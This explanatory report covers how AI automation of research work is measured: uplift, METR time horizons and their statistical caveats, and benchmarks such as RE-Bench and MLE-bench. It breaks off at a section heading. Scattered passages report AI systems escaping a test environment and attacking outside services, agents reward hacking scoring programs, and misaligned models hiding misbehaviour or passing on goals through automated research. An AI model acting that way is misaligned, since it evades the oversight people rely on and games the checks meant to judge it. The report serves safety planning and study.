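# AI automation of highly technical work: how it is measured and what it means for safety planning

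## What it means for AI to automate technical work, and why safety planners measure it

Artificial intelligence (AI) automates technical work when it takes over skilled tasks, such as programming or running experiments, from people. Most of the attention goes to AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of building better AI systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Developers and governments want to know how much of the remaining work AI can do, and how soon, because the answer affects how dangerous the next models could be and how long everyone has to prepare.

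However, the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the share of the work it does. Dividing the work into its parts helps show why.

### One working day

On a hypothetical but ordinary day, a research engineer at one of these companies spends an hour reading a new paper on filtering training data and another deciding which of several possible experiments to run. She spends three hours coding the experiment, then an hour watching the training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data, in case it crashes. Once she has the results, she spends an hour working out whether the improvement is real or a fluke, and the last hour persuading colleagues to give the idea more of the company's computing power, or compute.

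In *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) sort such tasks by the two roles that drive research at most leading companies. Research engineers write and debug code, monitor experiments and build datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, interpret surprising results and decide who gets compute. In practice the roles overlap, as in the day described above.

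*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, divides the work much more finely, into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Such a list helps readers interpret benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems on which developers compare models. When a score rises, readers can use the list to see which parts of the job the improvement covers and which it doesn't.

A job, however, involves more than completing a series of separate tasks. Epoch AI contrasts adapting one small model with running five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, also points to office politics. Someone with a new idea may spend months refining it, recruiting colleagues and persuading management to pay for the compute, all of which looks much harder to automate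 than coding.

The list of tasks also changes as AI takes some of them over. People may spend more time checking that experiments ran correctly, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Other tasks may disappear. For example, AI systems might not need the memo in which a researcher summarizes her findings. So "60% of tasks automated" would not mean that 60% of researchers were no longer needed.

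### Assistance, automation, uplift and acceleration

Writers on this subject use "automation" in different ways. Toner and colleagues apply it to any use of AI that speeds up AI R&D. In the narrower sense, automation means that AI does a piece of work without a person doing any part of it, and everything short of that is assistance. Epoch AI's rating scale is useful because it marks the steps in between. Applied to the engineer's three hours of coding, it runs like this:

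| Rating | Epoch AI's label | What happens to the coding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | She writes every line herself |
| 1 | Marginal | She occasionally looks up a command |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of it; she drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI writes large chunks under close direction; she stitches them together |
| 4 | Leads | She makes a high-level request, corrects course and approves the result |
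| 5 | Autonomous | AI does it all with little or no involvement from her |

Anthropic has rated its own R&D on this scale. Bodkin and colleagues report that, as of August 2026, its Claude models "led" 26% of the work and that more than 90% was rated "collaborates" or higher. A person still supervises and approves the work at the "leads" rating, so the 26% represents very heavy assistance.

If AI makes the engineer's coding and run-watching ten times faster, the four hours she spends on them shrink to 24 minutes, and her eight-hour day now takes 4.4 hours. Her uplift, the factor by which AI raises what she produces in a given time, is 8 ÷ 4.4, or about 1.8. Even if coding and watching took no time, her uplift would be only 2. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. The share that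 isn't sped up, 1 − *p*, limits the overall speedup to at most 1 ÷ (1 − *p*).

Acceleration is the factor by which AI progress as a whole runs faster than in some earlier period. It can differ from uplift because researchers still have to wait for compute to run experiments, and some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not move AI progress forward by four years.

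Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its models' abilities to the safeguards they require, had the same ambiguity. One passage described AI doubling the rate of progress, which could be read as doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) reworded it to specify overall progress in AI capabilities. The gap between the two readings is large. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Yet according to the forum post *AI hallucinating misleading information*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described capability growth as speeding up but still short of the policy's doubling.

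### What goes into a test

Tests usually evaluate an agent, which is an AI model given tools and a control program so that it can carry out a task over many steps. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster and asked it to investigate. Claude tried one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

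That comparison needs a human baseline, which is the time or score of skilled people on the same task. A cleaner example is a test that Anthropic repeats with every model. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold, and readers outside the field need that figure to judge whether 52-fold is a lot. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold result as a real-world training gain, since it depends on how inefficient the original code was. Researchers also use human baselines to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model can complete at a stated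 success rate.

A model may score low only because testers put too little effort into elicitation, which means getting its best performance through tools, prompts and computing power. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. For safety planning, underestimating a model's ability is worse than overestimating it, because a dangerous model can then look harmless.

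The speed-up test is also convenient because a computer can mark it in moments, which makes it a verifiable task. Choosing which experiment to run is a judgment task, because it takes an expert, or time, to tell whether the choice was good. Toner and colleagues describe "messy" tasks, with vague instructions, a lot of background to absorb, other people to deal with or no clear measure of success. Benchmarks contain far too few messy tasks, because clean ones are easier to write and mark.

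The researchers interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2024) drew a similar line. They all expected automation over the following five years to centre on coding and debugging, not on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Two years later, Anthropic wrote that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals. AI systems have begun to handle some research judgment too. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, cited by Chan and colleagues, they predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes outdid human experts. A computer can score these predictions, which test a small part of research judgment.

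Anthropic argues that the remaining gap may hold back progress less than it seems, because great ideas arrive years apart and most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

### Why AI research is the central case

Unlike AI that speeds up bridge design, AI that speeds up AI R&D produces better AI, which can speed up AI R&D again. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion" in this way. Recursive self-improvement is the current term for this loop, in which AI systems improve AI systems with little human work in between.

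OpenAI has announced that it aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, examined the letter's claims in August 2026. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but much weaker evidence on how much this would speed up AI development or what harm would follow.

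### Safeguards that arrive too late

One worry is that faster AI research would leave less time to prepare defences. If AI did enough of the research to fit a year's progress into a few months, new models would arrive sooner, and so would abilities that could help someone attack a computer network or engineer a virus. Engineers would still need time to test filters and patch software, health agencies to prepare countermeasures, and legislatures to pass laws. IFP points to the jump in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and considers what would happen if jumps of that size came every week or every day.

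Safety research might speed up too, but Chan and colleagues doubt that it would speed up as much, because safety is harder to measure than capability. A model that hides its misbehaviour can look just like one that behaves well. They also say that if AI became good at forecasting when and how attackers will strike before it became good at helping them, automation would leave people better protected at any given level of danger. A lot therefore depends on the order in which abilities arrive, which nobody can predict with much confidence.

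The worry doesn't depend on full automation either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that progress could still speed up enormously if AI handled all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only set the direction.

### Losing sight of how AI gets made

The other main worry is a gap between the oversight AI R&D needs and the oversight it gets. This worry would remain even if progress didn't speed up. Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI R&D as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it.

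The gap could widen if agents produce more code and experiments than people can read. Human review then becomes the bottleneck, as Anthropic says it already has. The company can slow down, hand the reviewing to other AI systems, or review less, and competition makes slowing down unattractive. Engineers who have stopped writing code gradually lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. A flaw can then slip into the next model, which helps build the one after it. In the worst case, a misaligned model, one with goals that its makers did not intend, deliberately uses its place in the process to pass those goals on.

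Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human reviewers long before AI writes anything too difficult for experts to follow. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help were then worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. Statements from a few insiders and a study of learners are weak evidence about whole companies, but both suggest that relying on AI weakens human review. Control has also failed in practice. IFP recounts that in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over a company computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

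Automation could also narrow the gap in oversight. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them around the clock, which human employees would not tolerate. AI tools can do some of the checking, and researchers freed from routine coding have more time for the rest, though they may spend that time making models more capable instead. Chan and colleagues distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight a company carries out, since it can own excellent monitoring tools and decide that using them costs too much. They also point out that a lab that needs only a handful of people will have few in a position to object to what it does.

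### Dangerous research in other fields

Anthropic's third concern extends beyond AI research. *Autonomy Threat Models*, the published notes on one of its model reports, describes systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or upset the balance of power. These fields include energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. In a policy proposal, Anthropic says automated research in key fields could worsen the risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

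Anthropic expects that skill at AI research would carry over to such fields, but participants at CSET's workshop were split. They disagreed about how much new data a system needs to learn an unfamiliar task, and about how far a field depends on slow trial and error, where each experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next. If systems need a lot of new data and fields depend heavily on trial and error, large effects elsewhere would lag behind the automation of AI labs, and governments could use that time.

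For now Anthropic treats AI R&D as an "early proxy" for the other fields, because it understands that field best. METR thinks this is probably right but wants an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence that compares the fields. If weapons research turned out to be easier to automate than AI research, a warning based on AI research would come too late.

### Why the evidence may not settle the dispute early

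In July 2025, CSET held a closed workshop over a day and a half with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and worth preparing for now, but they disagreed widely about how likely it is. Some expected rapid progress to very advanced systems, while others expected slower progress that levels off well before that.

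Toner and colleagues found that participants kept talking past each other because they pictured the process differently. In one picture, AI at first speeds up research by perhaps 20%, then by factors of ten, a hundred and a thousand, as each improvement helps produce the next. In another, automation rises in the same way, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, and progress stalls. People who think in terms of Amdahl's law expect the tasks that AI can't do to limit the overall pace. In the "expanding pie" picture, progress may be very fast but keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution.

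Different assumptions about automation lead to very different forecasts of AI progress. Hyperdimensional starts from an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a lab's methods become about 400% more efficient each year. With ten times as many researchers, most of them automated, that figure might rise to 4,000%, to 800%, or to just 480% if people had already been finding most of the worthwhile gains.

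The workshop found that data may not decide between these pictures in time, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence. In 2025, for example, models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. Sceptics saw this as a lack of general intelligence, while people expecting fast progress blamed clumsy software that a better tool would soon fix. When the share of automated tasks rises, those expecting fast progress expect the rise to continue, while sceptics reply that AI is taking the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and will soon run out of them.

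The order in which AI acquires skills makes the problem worse. Toner and colleagues rank the skills from lowest to highest as engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. Full automation requires the top two, but they knew of no benchmarks for either. Clear data on those skills may appear only shortly before full automation does. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how quickly AI moves from each level to the next.

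A year after the workshop, the evidence was still mixed. IFP noted in August 2026 that Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up.

### From a test score to a safety decision

Safety planners have to act before the debate is settled, usually on the basis of a test score. Getting from that score to a decision takes a series of inferences. The score has to reflect the best the agent can do. Success on short, tidy tasks has to carry over to whole projects, and then to real work with colleagues. Faster work by individuals has to result in faster AI progress. The developer then compares the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards or a fuller risk analysis. Someone has to judge how much danger remains and choose safeguards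 to match, and outsiders need enough information to check the reasoning.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to assess autonomous work by its model, Claude Opus 4.6, because the model had become too capable for most of the company's tests. The employees thought the model could not readily replace an entry-level researcher, and from this Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low. On the survey's most important question, however, the lowest probability that an employee could choose was "less than 50%". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field.

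## Measuring ability by how long a task takes a person

METR's best-known test measures a model's time horizon in hours of human work. Most people can picture a two-hour job, whereas a score of 63% on a coding benchmark means little to anyone who hasn't seen the questions. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's chart of the results helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

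The chart, from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, shows each model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time.

### From a task to a pass or a fail

The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. Most, 157, come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Another 66 are very short software tasks, and five are machine-learning research problems from the benchmark RE-Bench. A task of a few minutes might involve looking up a fact, while a longer one might involve training a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories.

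Each task comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result. METR also requires a task to be a single connected piece of work, something like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

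METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long they take. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A task typically gets about four attempts, and its official length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than the ordinary average is. If one engineer takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8) and the ordinary average is five. Nguyen and Fithian point out that 29% of the tasks had no valid human times, for example because too few people succeeded. For those tasks, METR uses an expert's estimate.

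Next, in the elicitation step, METR tries the model on a small practice set, chooses a control program that suits it and fixes technical faults. The agent then attempts each task in the main set several times, usually six to eight, and every run ends in a pass or a fail. An evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and takes at least a week or two.

Agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for this with AI models, keyword searches and its own staff, and several people review each suspicious run before anyone changes its score. METR also checks that the agent had enough tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, because an agent that runs out looks weaker than it is.

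### From passes and fails to hours

To turn the results into a number of hours, METR fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped line that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and *k* is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. A computer searches for the values of *h* and *k* that make the agent's actual passes and fails most probable. The calculation gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty variations on one puzzle don't dominate the result.

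Suppose *h* is 12 hours and *k* is 0.6, which is close to the result for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. For a 40-hour task, *t*/*h* is 3.33, and 3.33 raised to the power 0.6 is 2.06. The agent's chance of success is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 2.06), or about 33%.

Solving the formula for task length gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*, which is *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*k*). An agent with a 12-hour horizon therefore reaches 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 1.2 hours or less (12 × 0.25^1.67).

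The slope makes a big difference. If *k* were 1 and *h* still 12 hours, the 80% horizon would be three hours and the chance of success on the 40-hour task would be 23%. For anyone planning to leave an agent unsupervised, the 80% horizon, or a stricter one, matters more than the headline 50% figure.

The 80% figure is less reliable than the 50% one. As METR (2026) acknowledges in a January note on the method's limitations, one slope has to describe both ends of the curve. An agent that improves only on very long tasks gets a flatter curve, which can lower its 80% horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single broken task could distort the result.

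The choice of a logistic curve is also partly a matter of convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, compares the logistic curve with exponential decay, in which an agent faces the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. AI models rank in much the same order under both curves, and their horizons are similar. But the curves can differ a lot away from the 50% point. With a 12-hour horizon, exponential decay gives an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours and only a 10% chance of success on the 40-hour task.

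### What a horizon doesn't mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. According to METR, this is largely because they take fewer steps, often writing in one go a program that a person would write, test and revise.

An agent can fail tasks shorter than its horizon and complete longer ones. The agent in the worked example would fail about 7% of ten-minute tasks and complete 42% of 20-hour ones. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* incorrectly describes the horizon as the longest task an agent can do, although it then sets out the method correctly.

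An agent that completes half the tasks of a given length often succeeds consistently on some and fails consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome, while independent attempts would have agreed only about 60% of the time. For risk estimates, this means that retrying helps less than an average success rate would imply, because an agent will probably keep failing at a task it can't do.

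An AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of somebody's job. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to differ by several powers of ten across all valuable work. The suite leaves out even some parts of AI research, such as the hour that the engineer in the earlier example spent persuading colleagues to give her compute.

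### From minutes to more than a working day

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks. METR added 73 to the original 170, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly marked.

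The table below starts with five of those estimates. The last row shows Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured a few weeks later. The confidence intervals come from redrawing the task families, tasks and runs at random many times and refitting the curve each time.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
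| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5.3 to 66 hours |

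The estimated growth rate depends on the year the trend line starts. METR got a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days counting only from 2023, and 89 days counting only from 2024. A time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold.

The measured doubling time also depends on the tasks. With the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Switching to the new suite lowered the two GPT-4 estimates by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the estimates changed probably because the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the new suite better overall but admits that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks.

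On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought her forecast was much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, though, because the suite had so few hard tasks left. Cotra reports that, of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

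The long tasks also have the weakest human data. The January update increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Adding long tasks still narrowed the uncertainty. For Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, though models have since improved again.

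In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. This model was the last point on the original chart. Several later models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had no published horizon.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the replacement on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Models' ability is still growing exponentially on tasks that a computer can mark, but they remain weaker at tasks that require judgment.

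### How a few easy tasks can move the result

A mistake prompted METR to publish a detailed check of its own statistics in March 2026. The program that fitted the curves had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Fixing this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figures in the table predate the correction, except for Opus 4.6.

The check also showed that failures on very short tasks can raise a strong model's 50% horizon. The logistic formula predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so when an agent fails some of them, the fitting program flattens the whole curve to fit the failures. For a strong model, the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR tested this by altering Opus 4.6's record to show it passing every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours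 to nine. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

METR tried about a dozen alternative curves. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR compared the curves by hiding the results for one family of tasks at a time and predicting them from the others. The curve that predicted best gave every AI model the same slope, which suggests that the separate slopes behind the published horizons reflected a lot of noise.

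A few tasks can affect a model's horizon even more than the curve does. About 15% of the suite is public, so models could have seen those tasks during training. Leaving them out changed most horizons by 5–10%, but cut Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from the few RE-Bench problems. The scores look genuine, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on that kind of optimisation problem elsewhere.

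METR argues in its defence that reasonable choices of method generally give answers inside its published confidence intervals. That is true, but an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours covers both an agent that often can't finish a morning's work and one that can finish a week's. A safety threshold of, say, 20 hours would be no use for classifying this model, and METR's measurements above 16 hours are too unreliable to classify a stronger one.

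### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Checks of this kind rely on the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, which estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. With AI models as the candidates, the method estimates how hard each task is for AI, which they could then compare with how long the task takes people. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship with a spline, a flexible curve made of short pieces joined smoothly. METR had also experimented with splines but had fitted a separate one for each AI model, whereas Nguyen and Fithian fitted one for all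 26.

Over most of the range, a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, though, difficulty barely rises. On METR's chart, a move from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as a move from 30 minutes to five hours, since both are tenfold, but the second move is a much bigger increase in difficulty for an AI model.

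The new curves predicted results on hidden tasks better than METR's best version on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried. The improvement came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. The horizons of recent models change much less, but part of the early climb, when horizons went from a few minutes to half an hour, took less improvement than it appeared to. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

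They also noticed that when they plotted their estimates of each model's ability without converting them into human time, the chart looked almost identical to METR's and matched it more closely than their own time horizons did. This suggests METR's chart may be a good measure of the models' ability on these tasks, even if the hours on its axis are doubtful.

Time horizons could become less reliable as tasks get longer. None of the 228 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising steadily beyond that. Difficulty might level off again, so that a small improvement would raise the horizon from one week to five, or it might rise so steeply that real progress would barely change the horizon. They recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time alongside any new horizons, which seems especially sensible now that METR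 has added much longer tasks.

### How accurate are the human times?

The human times are themselves rough measurements. METR compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and concluded that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. If an expert estimates that a task takes 12 hours, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 3 to 48 hours.

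Errors like these don't simply cancel out. The tasks with the longest time estimates are partly the ones someone overestimated, so an agent can get credit for a 20-hour task that really takes ten. METR tried to correct for this by adding noise to the data, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though anything from no change to a 60% cut was plausible. A simpler check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%.

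Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. METR averages only the times from successful attempts, and the people who failed would presumably have needed longer. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 29, 2026), ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28–47%. So it isn't obvious whether the published figures are too high or too low.

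The post also considers human times that are all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one tester typically differs from another, which would make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis that ErnestScribbler ran. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, so the ratio between the horizons of this year's model and last year's stays the same, and so does the doubling time.

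If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, the resulting error would not cancel out. The times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and horizons would actually be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

### Extending the line

When the trend is steady, forecasts can be useful even if estimates of the current time horizon are quite uncertain. If horizons double every 131 days, an estimate that is 2.3 times too high makes a forecast wrong by only about five months, which planners could accept provided the trend continues.

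Past data can't settle whether it will. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four statistical models to the January 2026 data. All four describe the past about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

METR replies that its March 2025 paper compared an exponential trend with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date, and that the exponential fitted much better. It rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that tiny changes in the data lead to very different estimates of an S-curve's ceiling when only the early part of the curve is available. This sensitivity is a good reason not to predict a particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that no ceiling exists. The comparison also stopped in March 2025, before the rapid gains from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6.

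### Newcomers, tidy tasks and real jobs

METR times people who are new to the project. A contractor might spend an afternoon, mostly learning the code, on a fix that the program's regular maintainer could make in half an hour. METR accepts that its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take in her own job. It argues that the comparison is fair because the agent is also new to the project, and suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. That is reasonable, but companies mostly want to know how AI compares with their existing staff, and a 12-hour horizon represents less than 12 hours of those employees' work.

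The tasks are also tidier than most work, and METR found that agents did worse on the messier ones even within its original suite. Code can pass every automatic test and still be unacceptable to colleagues. In a later study, agents' performance dropped substantially when assessors judged the work as a whole instead of relying on such tests.

The time a task takes a person may be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI in other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian recount that when METR tried its method on video understanding, the time people needed was only weakly related to whether AI succeeded, and METR doubted that a horizon made sense for those tasks. A study by Mertens and colleagues found a similarly weak link across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, though the formula would still have produced a number of hours in both cases.

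Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that projections from METR's chart far exceed the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. But a horizon can also make agents look weaker than they are. By March 2026, as Cotra notes, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into computer instructions) and had ported a huge game. Each project would have taken a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than a naive reading of the agents' horizons would have suggested. All three projects had very precise specifications.

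## Benchmarks that compare AI with technical professionals

Another way to measure AI's ability is to give an agent the same job as a professional and compare the results. Unlike a time horizon, this comparison works even when long tasks are no harder for AI than short ones. In July 2026, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety reported in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that this was true of the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects. AI models did at least as well on projects that had taken people a long time as on quick ones, so a time horizon made no sense for this benchmark.

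Scoring is the hard part. Benchmark designers can measure a quantity such as speed, grade the work against a long checklist, or ask people which piece of work is better. Their choice greatly affects how capable AI looks.

### A measured result in a fixed time

METR's RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues published in 2024, consists of seven machine-learning research problems. According to *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), a survey, the aim is to reduce either a program's running time or a model's loss, a measure of its errors. The AI agent or human expert starts with a working but mediocre solution and has a fixed number of hours to improve it.

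Seconds and losses can't be averaged together, so METR puts every result on a common scale. The starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution, written by an expert, scores 1:

score = (result − start) ÷ (reference − start)

Suppose the starting solution has a loss of 5.0 and the reference solution a loss of 3.0. An agent that reaches 3.5 scores (3.5 − 5.0) ÷ (3.0 − 5.0), or 0.75. An agent that reaches 2.8 beats the reference and scores 1.1. The score also depends on how hard the expert tried. If the reference solution had only reached 4.0, the agent with a loss of 3.5 would have scored 1.5.

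With two hours per problem, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times faster than a person, but extra time helped them much less than it helped the experts. A developer who tested only with a two-hour limit would have concluded that AI had overtaken the experts, even though real research projects last much longer.

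Agents have improved a lot since then, as Claude Opus 4.6's strong results on RE-Bench problems showed.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) compares AI agents with the human entrants in 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model from a set of data. An agent has 24 hours per competition and wins a medal if its score would have earned one against the human entrants (*AutoMLGen*, 2025). OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model in the 2024 tests, won at least a bronze in 16.9% of the competitions.

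A score like this measures the control program as well as the model. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that the same model's performance on this kind of task can vary dramatically with the control program.

### A checklist with thousands of items

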